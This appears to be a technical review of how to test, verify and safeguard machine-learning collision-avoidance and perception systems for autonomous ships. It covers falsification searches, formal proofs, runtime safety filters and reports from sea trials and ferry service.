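DNV has written much fuller requirements, covering Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan et al., 2025). Their version of Rule 17 replaces the words that call for judgement with times. Own ship must hold its course and speed while a target on a collision course is more than 7 minutes away, may act after that, must act at 5 minutes, and must never let the target come within 2 minutes. They present these limits as examples that depend on the vessel and the place.

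### How the search chooses the next scenario

An early maritime version of this method is *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, by Torben and colleagues. The paper, from 2022, had two motives, to cover more scenarios and to make testing more formal. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a smooth surface through the scores obtained so far. For every untested scenario $x$ it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common rule is to run next the scenario with the lowest value of

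$$\mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ sends the search to unexplored regions and a smaller one to regions that already look bad.

If such a search finds no breach, the model can still provide a confidence estimate for the scenarios between the tested ones, which most searches do not offer. But the estimate assumes that the score varies smoothly. A policy may pass behind a target approaching at 9.0 knots and cut ahead of one at 9.1, and a smooth surface fitted through a few dozen points can miss such a jump. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of ships.

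Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that tries to make the system fail. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used one such policy to control two target ships, giving each up to five new waypoints per run. The policy receives positions, speeds and rudder commands but no information about the internal workings of the system under test, so testers can use it on software whose code the supplier keeps secret. Its reward favours collisions and discourages abrupt changes of course.

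After 10 million training steps, the attacker caused a collision in 68 of 100 starting situations. Five repetitions of the training, each taking about five days on 64 processor cores, gave between 64 and 69 collisions. Both targets were trying to hit own ship, so the 68% is not a failure rate for traffic at sea. The system under test also deals with threats one at a time, which was a known weakness.

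The 32 situations without a collision are weak evidence of safety. In some, the targets were too slow or too far away to reach own ship. In another, this attacker found no collision, but an attacker trained with a different algorithm found one by turning much more sharply. The result therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the system.

Sitorus and colleagues then replaced the system with one that turned to port instead of starboard. The attacker had learned to exploit starboard turns, so collisions fell from 68 to 19. After another 10 million steps of training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations. Comparing two products with an attacker trained on only one of them will therefore make the other look safer.

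### Training on the failures

Developers can also use the failures they find to improve a policy, as Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues did in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (October 2025). They simulated two vessels in open water and tested only encounters in which own ship has to give way.

The requirement applies once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds. Own ship must then change course by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and be clear of the collision course within 150 seconds. Even at the highest turning acceleration the simulator allows, a vessel on a steady course needs about 53 seconds to turn 20 degrees, so it must start turning within about 22 seconds.

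Some requirements apply only if an encounter develops. If none does, the system complies without doing anything, and an ordinary score cannot distinguish this from a good manoeuvre. Müller and colleagues therefore calculate two scores. Until there is an encounter, the optimiser steers the other vessel towards creating one. It then searches for ways to make own ship break the rule. The other vessel must obey its own rules throughout, holding its course and speed when it is the stand-on vessel and turning to starboard when the two meet head-on. This means own ship is at fault if it breaks the rule, but it also excludes the late and wrong turns that real mariners make.

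In every round of training, the program searches for 16 new scenarios, running up to 320 simulations for each. It adds them to a pool, replacing the oldest entries, and the policy trains on scenarios drawn at random from that pool. The researchers tried three optimisers. CMA-ES samples scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those with the lowest scores. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates towards the best found so far. Simulated annealing makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The comparison policy trained on random encounters. The researchers trained each version ten times.

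| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested on random scenarios** | | |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Got into an encounter covered by the rules | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Complied, counting only those encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Complied, counting all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| **Tested on found failures** | | |
| Complied, counting only encounters | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
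| Complied, counting all scenarios | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

The ranges cover the three optimisers, which performed almost equally well. Training on failures clearly helped, cutting breaches in random scenarios from about 22% of encounters to 10 or 11%. The random scenarios give the fairer comparison, because the baseline policy had trained on the same kind of scenario and the researchers had tuned the training settings for it in 90 trial runs. The second test favours the other policies, because its scenarios came from the pools they had trained on.

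The benefit looks smaller over whole scenarios. The share of scenarios with a breach fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, because the policies trained on failures got into encounters more often. They also reached their goals much less often, which Müller and colleagues attribute to larger evasive turns that leave the vessel further from its destination. The main results do not include a collision rate, so it is unclear whether the vessels that failed to arrive were delayed or had collided.

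The search improved the policies, but even after this training they broke the rule in more than a quarter of the encounters designed to make them fail. The researchers propose adding a separate safeguard before any policy goes to sea. They also warn against simply adding more vessels, because rules written for pairs of ships can then require contradictory actions, and the search would produce "failures" that no system could avoid.

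### How much a search can cover

Describing one target takes at least five numbers, such as its bearing, distance, course, speed and the time it turns. Ten values for each number give 100,000 combinations. Three targets give $10^{15}$ combinations, which would take about 32 years to simulate at a million encounters a second, so every practical search leaves almost all of them untested.

Testing in real traffic can also miss rare failures. Pedersen and colleagues assume that traffic situations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which sea trials and the first months of service reveal the common failures, while others might appear only after 10, 100 or 1,000 years. But if 1,000 ships use the same policy, a situation that each ship meets once every 1,000 years on average will occur somewhere in the fleet about once a year.

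A search can also help estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how much it over-represents each scenario. Suppose a program generates a dangerous kind of encounter 1,000 times as often as it occurs at sea, and 50 out of 10,000 runs end in failures of this kind. Each failure then counts as a thousandth of a failure, which gives an estimated rate of 5 in a million. This technique, called importance sampling, needs far fewer runs than random testing. However, the factor of 1,000 is hard to establish because it has to come from traffic records that contain very few such encounters. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure the search never produced.

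### Synthetic images and radar

Most of these tests give the collision-avoidance system the positions of other vessels directly. To test a perception network, the simulator has to generate realistic sensor data. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* does this for cameras, lidar and radar, and labels camera images and lidar points automatically, since it sets every vessel's position. Its developers cite research in which synthetic camera images improved detectors on real data.

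However, simulated images are easier to use for improving a detector than for testing one. A later test on real photographs will show whether unrealistic training images did harm, but no later step corrects the score if the test images are unrealistic. A network may miss a simulated boat because the boat is drawn badly, or find it because the simulated water has less clutter than real water.

*Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a network only on synthetic images and tested it on real ones, which is the right order, but the task was to find sea urchins under water. The study used urchins partly because their shape is simple and rigid, so that building realistic models would not dominate the experiment. A small boat half hidden by spray, with people moving about in it, is much harder to model.

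*Synthetic-to-Real Domain Bridging for Single-View 3D Reconstruction of Ships for Maritime Monitoring* (2026) describes a network, also trained only on synthetic data, that reconstructs a ship's three-dimensional shape from one picture. It was accurate on synthetic test images, and its results on real photographs looked plausible, but the researchers could not measure the accuracy of those results because nobody had recorded the ships' true shapes. Plausible-looking results are not enough for a safety case, since a detector that misses one kayak in five also looks convincing in most pictures.

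A developer could check a simulator by recording real encounters, rebuilding each one in the simulator and running the same network on both versions. The results would need to match boat by boat, not only on average. If the network misses 10 boats out of 100 in both versions, but not the same 10, the simulator has reproduced the miss rate but not its causes, and it will predict badly in new conditions. The conditions for which a developer most needs simulation, such as a low hull among breaking waves at night, also have the fewest recordings for comparison.

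Simulated radar has the same problem. A small fibreglass boat returns an echo not much stronger than the waves around it, so whether a network detects it depends on how the simulator models the strongest wave echoes. A network trained and tested with one wave model may learn to rely on patterns in that model that are absent at sea. Few people could spot unrealistic waves in a simulated radar return, though they notice them in a simulated camera image.

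Computing time is a further obstacle, because drawing realistic images takes far more computation than moving points on a chart. If the simulator runs no faster than real time, the 300,000 encounters that took 16 hours on 64 processors would take 65 days.

The alternative is to leave out the images and simulate only the errors that perception makes. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) add modelled sensing errors to the true positions in a traffic simulator and study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of that input. A tester can use this to work out how early the system must detect a small boat, then check on real recordings whether the perception network detects boats that early. Neither test needs realistic synthetic images of the sea.

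Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, offers a way to combine such results. In contract-based design, each component has a contract that sets out what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. Simulation helps check whether the component meets that contract. The approach works only if the error model includes long periods when particular boats go undetected, as well as random noise.

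Testers can also replace part of the simulator with a real ship. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel describe tests in which a physical vessel avoids simulated traffic, so that a near-collision endangers nobody. The tests exposed limitations in the collision-avoidance function of a track control system. Using a real vessel removes doubts about how the simulator models the hull and engine, but it does not test a neural network that processes camera images, because the simulated ships do not appear in those images.

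### Why a found failure is worth having

These limits weaken simulation as proof that a system is safe, but they matter much less when the aim is to find faults. One collision refutes a claim that a policy always gives way, however unusual the scenario. The simulator also doesn't need to be realistic in every respect, because an engineer can replay the run and judge whether the same thing could happen at sea. If the collision is an artefact of the simulator, the developer has wasted only a few hours.

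Sea trials can't replace this kind of testing, because it is too dangerous to put two loaded tankers on a collision course to test a policy, and no crew can repeat an encounter exactly after a software update. In simulation, a developer can save every failure found and rerun thousands of them overnight on each new version to check whether a repair has brought back an earlier fault. That is a good reason to require such searches even from developers who can't use them to show a failure rate.

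A flag state can also test the search itself by asking the developer to plant known faults in copies of the system and report how many the search finds, and after how many runs. If it finds 18 faults out of 20, a clean result on the real system is stronger evidence than if it finds 5, though still only for faults like those planted. The port-turning system that Sitorus and colleagues tried had a fault that their search could not report. Turning to port for a ship on the starboard side is a plain departure from normal practice under the COLREGs, but the search counted only collisions and long deviations from the route.

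## Proofs and runtime safeguards

A proof can cover every case in a defined set, including encounters never tried in a search for failures, but it holds only under its assumptions. Researchers have proved modest results about neural networks and much stronger ones about ships on which ordinary software restricts what a network can do. Most of the stronger results assume that the positions of other vessels are known.

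### Bounding the output of a network

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some range. Suppose a tiny policy receives one number, the distance $x$ to a crossing target in nautical miles. It returns a rudder angle $y$ in tens of degrees, positive to starboard, using two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x+1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+1.5.$$

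An engineer wants to prove that the policy never orders port rudder while the target is between 1 and 2 nautical miles away. Interval bound propagation starts with that range and computes bounds on the network's values one layer at a time. Here $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 2 and 3. The smallest output these ranges allow is $1-3+1.5=-0.5$ and the largest is $3-2+1.5=2.5$, which correspond to rudder orders of 5 degrees to port and 25 degrees to starboard.

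The proof fails even though the policy's real output is always to starboard, between 5 and 15 degrees. The bound is too wide because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs at 1 mile, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs at 2 miles. Splitting the range of distances in half solves the problem. The same arithmetic gives 0 to 15 degrees from 1 to 1.5 miles, and 5 to 20 degrees from 1.5 to 2 miles. Neither interval includes port rudder, so the two calculations prove that the policy never orders it at any distance between 1 and 2 miles.

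Splitting becomes impractical with millions of inputs because halving the range of each additional input doubles the number of boxes to check. Five inputs give 32 boxes, but a colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million inputs. An exact method may also have to consider separately the cases where a neuron outputs zero and where it does not, so $n$ undecided neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Better tools delay this growth. The winner of the 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. In the example, these formulas reduce to $y=x-0.5$, which gives the exact range on the first attempt.

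Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The networks in their contest range from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs and 13,000 parameters, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters but only 18 test cases. The contest's version of the YOLO detector is much smaller than the usual ones and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. At that size, the small boat half a nautical mile away in the earlier example would be about a quarter of a pixel wide. *LipSSD*, published in July 2026, also describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models.

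Verifiers can also make mistakes. The verification contest awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Many of their algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A developer who compresses a network to fit a ship's hardware would have to verify the compressed version.

### A stable answer can be wrong

For camera networks, researchers usually try to prove robustness. Given an image $x$, the network $f$ should return the same answer for every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs by more than $\varepsilon$:

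$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x).$$

The property takes various forms for object detectors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar images, requires a detection to keep its class and a high enough confidence score. Both forms apply only to objects that the network has already found in the original image. If it misses a kayak in that image and in every slightly altered copy, its output is stable, and neither form reveals the missed kayak.

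In fog, a network can be provably robust and still unable to tell whether a boat is there. In the earlier example with 1,000 metres of visibility, the small boat keeps 6% of its contrast, so a hull that would normally differ from the water by 50 brightness levels out of 255 differs by only 3. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 levels, the permitted changes are large enough to erase the boat. A network proved to give the same answer under all permitted changes therefore gives the same answer with and without the boat.

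A useful requirement would instead refer to boats and distances. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounds how far a detected box around an airport runway can shift under small image changes, but does not specify the distance at which the detection should be stable. That distance depends on how much room the vehicle needs to manoeuvre, so it cannot be determined from pixels.

### Proving the manoeuvre instead of the network

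Policy networks are much smaller than camera networks. The one in Krasowski and Althoff's *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) has 27 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, or about 9,000 weights, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. But proving a bound on one rudder command would not show that a whole manoeuvre is lawful. Krasowski and Althoff therefore leave the network unverified and restrict it to actions that other software has already checked.

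They write the COLREGs in temporal logic, using the operators "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "at some moment" ($\mathbf{F}$) from the previous section. With their settings, in seconds, the rule for giving way in a crossing is

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{crossing}\Rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,130]}(\text{turn})\wedge\mathbf{F}_{[60,200]}(\text{no collision course})\bigr).$$

Whenever own ship has to give way in a crossing that persists, it must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds and be clear of the collision course within 200. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* later used a similar formula to search for breaches. Here it serves to prevent them:

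1. The software projects both ships up to 7 minutes ahead and works out which rule applies, if any.
2. If own ship must give way, a search tries turns in the required direction, in segments of 40 seconds. It keeps a manoeuvre only if own ship stays clear of the other vessel, assumed to hold its course and speed, and ends off the collision course.
3. The policy chooses among the manoeuvres that passed. If own ship must stand on, the only available action is to hold course and speed.
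4. The software also calculates the other ship's reachable set, meaning every position it could occupy in the next 3 minutes. If own ship's straight path meets that set, a hand-written emergency controller takes over.

The reachable set covers speeds up to 10 metres per second and accelerations up to 0.045 metres per second squared. In 3 minutes, the maximum acceleration can carry a ship $\tfrac12\times0.045\times180^2\approx730$ metres to either side of its expected position. In the worked crossing encounter, if own ship had not yet turned, it would enter emergency mode roughly 2.1 kilometres from the target, about four and a half minutes before the two ships would collide.

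Krasowski and Althoff prove that a policy restricted in this way always complies with their formal rules, but not that it never collides. The emergency controller has three coded responses, such as turning 90 degrees away from a ship that is nearly dead ahead. Because the COLREGs do not define a state in which a ship stays safe indefinitely, Krasowski and Althoff had no specification against which to verify that these responses minimise risk. There is also no proof that the rules can always be satisfied. Someone has to tune the time limits by hand so that an encounter begins early enough for the ship to finish its turn before an emergency.

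They trained ten policies of each kind and tested them on 600 constructed encounters and 49 taken from AIS records off the US coast.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Time under the emergency controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructed encounters** | | | |
| Rules in the reward, no restriction | 90.7% | 2.85% | – |
| The same, restricted after training | 47.6% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Restricted during training | 86.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
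| **Recorded encounters** | | | |
| Rules in the reward, no restriction | 84.7% | 0.41% | – |
| The same, restricted after training | 82.4% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Restricted during training | 78.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

The restriction eliminated collisions in the constructed encounters, and it reduced progress only slightly if the policy had trained with it. The recorded encounters are weaker evidence, because the 0.41% collision rate represents 2 collisions in 490 runs. The restricted policies also broke no rules, but the researchers counted breaches using the same formal rules that had restricted the policies, so that result confirms only that the software works as designed. An officer might well dispute the software's thresholds. In the worked encounter, it would not treat the target as a collision risk for the first 13 of the 20 minutes.

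| Subject | What the guarantee assumes | What can differ at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Other ships | One power-driven vessel, no faster than 19 knots | Several vessels at once, sailing boats, fast ferries |
| Own ship | It takes up any permitted turning rate at once | Large ships respond to the rudder after a delay |
| Perception | The other ship's position, course and speed are known without error | Noisy tracks and undetected boats |
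| Setting | Open water without obstacles or traffic lanes, and no encounter already under way | Coasts, straits and harbour approaches |

The limit of one other vessel comes partly from the law. When several ships meet, the COLREGs can impose contradictory duties, and no proof can show that a ship complies with all of them.

### Perception contracts

The assumption of error-free perception is the least realistic, and a perception contract replaces it with a stated bound. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied the idea to aircraft that land by camera. Let $x$ be the true situation, $h(x,e)$ what the perception software reports in environment $e$ (fog, say), and $M(x)$ the set of reports that the contract permits. The contract must meet two conditions:

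$$\text{conformance: } h(x,e)\in M(x),\qquad \text{correctness: } f(x,g(y))\in R\ \text{ for every } y\in M(x).$$

Here $R$ is a set of safe situations, $g$ the controller and $f$ the vehicle's movement over one step. Correctness means the controller keeps the vehicle safe after any permitted report. Conformance means the real perception software never produces a report outside the permitted set. If both hold whenever the vehicle is in $R$, it never leaves $R$.

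It can be easy to design a controller that allows for a known limit on perception error. Suppose a ship must start turning at least 600 metres from an obstacle, and its camera network may overestimate distances by up to 15%. The ship will turn in time if the controller starts the turn when the reported distance falls to 690 metres. It is harder to show that the error never exceeds 15%.

Miao, Darir and Mitra tested this approach on simulated cars in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (September 2026). A car's true situation is not known while it is driving, so they used the contract in reverse. They trained a second network, on 5,000 examples from 3 hours of simulated driving, to estimate which situations could have produced each report. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were real.

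The researchers tried 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them, and with the learned perception it was safe in 9, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by an average of only 2.8%. In the remaining 12, the true situation had fallen outside the estimated set, so the theorem no longer applied. Only 91.2% of the test data conformed to the contract, so the central assumption failed for about one report in eleven. The results are good evidence that allowing for perception errors helps, but they also show that a valid theorem can rest on an assumption that is often false.

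At sea, a developer could try to establish an error bound by fitting a hired dinghy with an accurate satellite receiver and comparing its true position with the reported one. If the bound held throughout 300 independent encounters, the $3/p$ rule would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and the safety proof would be subject to that same rate. Engineers can derive part of the error bound for radar and AIS from the width of the radar beam and the accuracy of the receiver, but for a camera network they have only the data. The bound applies only to the weather, light and vessel types in those encounters.

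A limit on position error does not cover a boat that the network never detects. A maritime contract would therefore need a second clause stating, for example, that the network detects every boat above a certain length before it comes within a certain distance of the ship. That distance depends on how quickly the ship can turn.

### A checkable controller that overrules a learned one

A developer can also use the Simplex architecture, which pairs the learned controller, high-performing but unverified, with a simple, safe one. A monitor selects which controller commands the vehicle and switches to the safe one when danger threatens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller does not have to match the learned one's performance. It could ignore schedule and fuel costs as long as it keeps the ship out of danger. In some versions,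 including the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, an aircraft system whose backup manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground is a predefined roll and pull-up. A single fixed manoeuvre is rarely enough for ships, because a turn that avoids one danger may lead into another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup controller, so even the backup may be a neural network or a predictive planner. The proof must then cover the checking software and its model of the ship and the traffic instead.

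*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design. The monitor has to switch before the ship is visibly in danger, while the backup manoeuvre can still succeed.

### When a slow-turning ship must switch

If the learned policy fails to give way in the earlier crossing example, the backup is a 30-degree turn to starboard. The ships should pass at least half a nautical mile apart. To achieve this, a ship that could change course instantly would have to turn at least 6.3 minutes before the ships would otherwise collide.

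A real ship needs longer. Suppose its steady rate of turn $r$ is half a degree per second, and the delay $T$ in its response to the rudder is 30 seconds. To a good approximation, the gradual turn has the same effect as an instant one made later, so the monitor must switch at

$$t_{\text{switch}}\approx t_{\text{instant}}+T+\frac{\Delta\psi}{2r}+t_{\text{confirm}},$$

where $\Delta\psi$ is the change of course and $t_{\text{confirm}}$ the time the software needs to confirm the track and act. The turn lasts 60 seconds, half of which counts, so the order must come about 7.3 minutes before the collision. With another 40 seconds for confirmation, the monitor needs a reliable track at 8 minutes, when the target is still 2 nautical miles away.

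A sharper turn of 60 degrees could be ordered as late as about 5 minutes before the collision, but the ship would stray further from its route and might meet other traffic. Under the example limits DNV proposed for Rule 17, a stand-on ship should hold its course until 7 minutes remain, which may already be too late for a gentle backup turn.

The small boat that nothing aboard detects until it is half a nautical mile away is a harder case. If the ship orders the 30-degree turn immediately, it passes about 145 metres from the boat, measured between their centres. To pass at 200 metres, it would have to order the turn at about 0.6 nautical miles, before anything aboard has detected the boat, and no switching rule can make up for the late detection. But the calculation gives the missing number for a perception contract. This ship's sensors must report such a boat at a distance of at least 0.6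 nautical miles plus the distance covered while the software confirms the track.

### Control barrier functions

A switch hands over control completely, while a control barrier function limits the learned controller gradually. It is a formula $h$ that is positive when the ship is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For two vessels a distance $d$ apart that should stay at least $r_s$ apart, a common choice is

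$$h=d^2-r_s^2,\qquad\text{with the condition}\qquad \dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ a positive constant. The condition caps the closing speed at $\alpha(d^2-r_s^2)/2d$. With a safety radius of 15 metres and $\alpha$ at 1 per second, two boats may close at 11.3 metres per second when 30 metres apart, 4.4 at 20 metres and 1.0 at 16 metres. At 15 metres they may not close at all. As long as the boats can obey the condition, they never cross the edge.

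Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for small uncrewed boats in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*. At each step the filter finds the command $u$ closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\dot h_{\text{own}}(u)+\dot h_{\text{other}}^{\min}\ge-\alpha h.$$

The second term is the worst contribution the other vessel could make, so the boats do not have to share their intentions. The guarantee does require each boat to know the other's position, heading, maximum speed and maximum turning rate. Each boat must also be able to move at least as fast as the other, which a cargo ship facing a speedboat cannot do.

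In the simulations, four boats crossed a 64-metre circle at the same time, with small random currents. The results cover 100,000 encounters for each set-up. A near miss means two boats came within 10 metres of each other, and a collision means they came within 3 metres.

| Set-up | Near misses | Collisions | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded COLREGs behaviour | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter | 174 | 0 | 25% |
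| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

The filter clearly helped, and combining it with the rules worked best. In theory the filter keeps boats 15 metres apart, but with the filter alone they came within 10 metres of each other 174 times. Paine and colleagues explain that the constraints sometimes have no solution, for example when boats start too close together or drift in wind and current. The software then relaxes the constraints as little as possible. In an hour of trials on the water, three uncrewed boats also avoided a crewed boat whose driver sometimes broke the rules on purpose.

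The formula does not transfer directly to a large ship. With the same $\alpha$ and a radius of half a nautical mile, the basic condition would not limit a 15-knot approach until the target was 8 metres outside that radius. The 2-metre-per-second boats can respond in time, but a ship that takes a minute to turn cannot, so its barrier function has to include the turning delay.

A predictive safety filter accounts for such delays by simulating the ship's motion. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) used one to correct the commands of a learned policy steering a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship. The filter looks for the smallest change to the policy's command that gives a safe path over the next 25 seconds and ends in a state from which the ship can remain safe. The researchers established this ability to remain safe only for a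 simplified, linear model of the ship.

In simulations of three Norwegian coastal areas with recorded traffic, the filtered policy collided in 3 of 300 runs. In the Trondheim fjord, the filter cut collisions from 17% of runs to none. One of the three collisions happened because the filter predicted that another ship would go straight, but that ship turned towards own ship. The filter also tends to act at the last moment because it makes the smallest possible change. Acting this late may prevent a collision but still breach Rule 8, which calls for action in ample time.

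### Why stopping is not always safe

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically just halts the system. That works for a warehouse robot, and often for a car, but a ship cannot stop quickly. IMO's manoeuvring standard generally allows a full-astern stop to take up to 15 ship lengths, or 2.6 kilometres for a ship of 175 metres. Krasowski and Althoff's ship is also 175 metres long, but its emergency controller is allowed to brake at 0.24 metres per second squared, which would stop it from 12 knots in about 80 metres. A proof that assumes such braking would not hold for a real ship of that size.

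A stopped ship is not necessarily safe either. It steers poorly at low thrust, and Paine and colleagues had to add this effect to their simulator even for small boats. In a current of 1 knot it drifts half a nautical mile in 30 minutes, perhaps onto a shoal or into a traffic lane. Unless it is anchored, moored or aground, the COLREGs still class it as under way, and it keeps its duties towards other vessels.

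The best backup therefore depends on where the ship is. In shallow, sheltered water it might anchor, and a vessel with suitable thrusters might hold its position. Elsewhere it might head for water the chart shows to be clear, at the lowest speed at which it can still steer. Each backup needs its own check, repeated as the ship moves, and a proof can usually cover only the next several minutes.

### What needs certifying, and what the safeguard cannot detect

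These designs are attractive mainly because only the safeguard has to meet the strictest standard. A closest-approach check or a barrier condition fits the methods of IEC 61508. The learned policy can be fully opaque, and its developers can retrain it without redoing the proof as long as the safeguard, the ship and the sensors stay the same. This is a strong argument for learned manoeuvring, where the safeguard can check the network's proposed action before the rudder moves.

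Runtime safeguards give much weaker protection against errors in learned perception. A safeguard that receives its tracks from the same camera network as the policy will approve a course into a boat that the network has missed. Suppose the policy mishandles 1 encounter in 100, the safeguard fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of those errors, and perception misses 1 in 200 vessels on a collision course. The ship would then fail in about 1.5% of encounters without the safeguard and about 0.5% with it. A perfect safeguard using the same tracks would still leave the rate at 0.5%, because it could not correct for the missed vessels.

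The published experiments mostly avoid this problem. Vaaler and colleagues first gave their filter only lidar data, and it failed to prevent some collisions with moving ships. They then gave the filter the true position, shape and velocity of every ship, which the learned policy did not receive. The Singapore study found with its simple check that errors in the tracks matter too.

A safeguard that uses radar, AIS and the electronic chart, with no learned component, can protect the ship from large vessels and the shore even when the camera network fails. An out-of-distribution detector could also trigger a slowdown in unfamiliar scenes, but it could not locate the danger. For a kayak that neither radar nor AIS detects, the developer still has to show by testing that the camera network detects it early enough for the ship to turn.

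## Sea trials, ships in service and human supervision

Learned components are already used at sea, mostly as lookout aids on ships with a full crew. Owners and suppliers mainly report how many ships carry a system or what it did on a voyage, but a safety case requires figures on how many vessels the system missed and how often a person had to step in. None of the accidents described below has been traced to a learned component, but in the best documented one a person ashore was supposed to be watching.

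### Demonstrations, trials and service

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once. An instrumented trial also compares the system's output with measured true values, such as the position of a boat that carries an accurate receiver. Routine service exposes the system to months of weather and traffic that nobody selected, but usually nobody records the true values needed to check its output.

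| Case | Kind of experience | Learned functions | People aboard | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai and Anduril, California | Demonstration | Sensor fusion described as "AI-enabled" | Unclear | The two companies |
| Ferry Bastø VI, Norway | Trial during normal service | Probably recognition in camera images | Ferry crew and passengers | Project partners and a public funder |
| Four MEGURI 2040 ships, Japan | Trials, then commercial service | Not specified | Crew | The programme's funder and participants |
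| Container ship Zhi Fei, China | Commercial service | Not specified | Unclear | Developer and press |
| Orca AI at Seaspan | Service on 100 ships | Recognition in camera images | Full crew | A manager who led the rollout, and the seller |

The shortest of these was a run of about 3.5 hours near Long Beach in October 2026. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes it, based on the companies' statement. HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, and Anduril, an American defence company, used a 368-ton offshore support vessel. They report that it navigated autonomously, accepted new assignments, worked with other vessels and responded to system failures while shore stations monitored it. An HD Hyundai executive called it an "uncrewed vessel", but it is unclear from the article whether a safety crew was aboard.

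The US and South Korean navies and the classification society ABS took part, so the companies were not the only witnesses. But the published account includes no assessment from the navies or ABS, and it doesn't report passing distances or the number of encounters or interventions. Even if nothing went wrong in the 3.5 hours, the $3/p$ rule would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.9 per hour. The companies also called this the first demonstration of autonomous ship technology in US waters. That can be true only in some narrow sense, since the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California in 2025.

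### The ferry Bastø VI

Bastø VI carries passengers and vehicles across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. It made automatic crossings before the learned lookout system was installed. The Maritime Executive's *"Adaptive" Ferry Enters Regular Service* describes a crossing from quay to quay at the press of a button, followed by a six-month trial in which the captain remained in charge. Following a known route between two fixed quays is mainly a control problem and does not require the ship to recognise a kayak.

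The later project, SAFEMATE, ran from 2021 to 2026 and dealt with recognition. DNV, the ferry company Torghatten, two Kongsberg companies and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built a system that uses cameras, radar and AIS to detect uncharted obstacles and warn the navigator, according to DNV's *Routeing and collision avoidance support system for ferries*. Recognising objects in the camera images is the function most likely to use machine learning, although DNV does not identify the method in its descriptions.

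The route suited a trial because the ferry repeats the same crossing many times a day among commercial ships, other ferries and leisure boats, so engineers can compare the system's advice in similar situations. DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* reports that the prototype produced useful results in the first year. The crew kept their normal duties, so the ferry still had a look-out if the system missed a boat.

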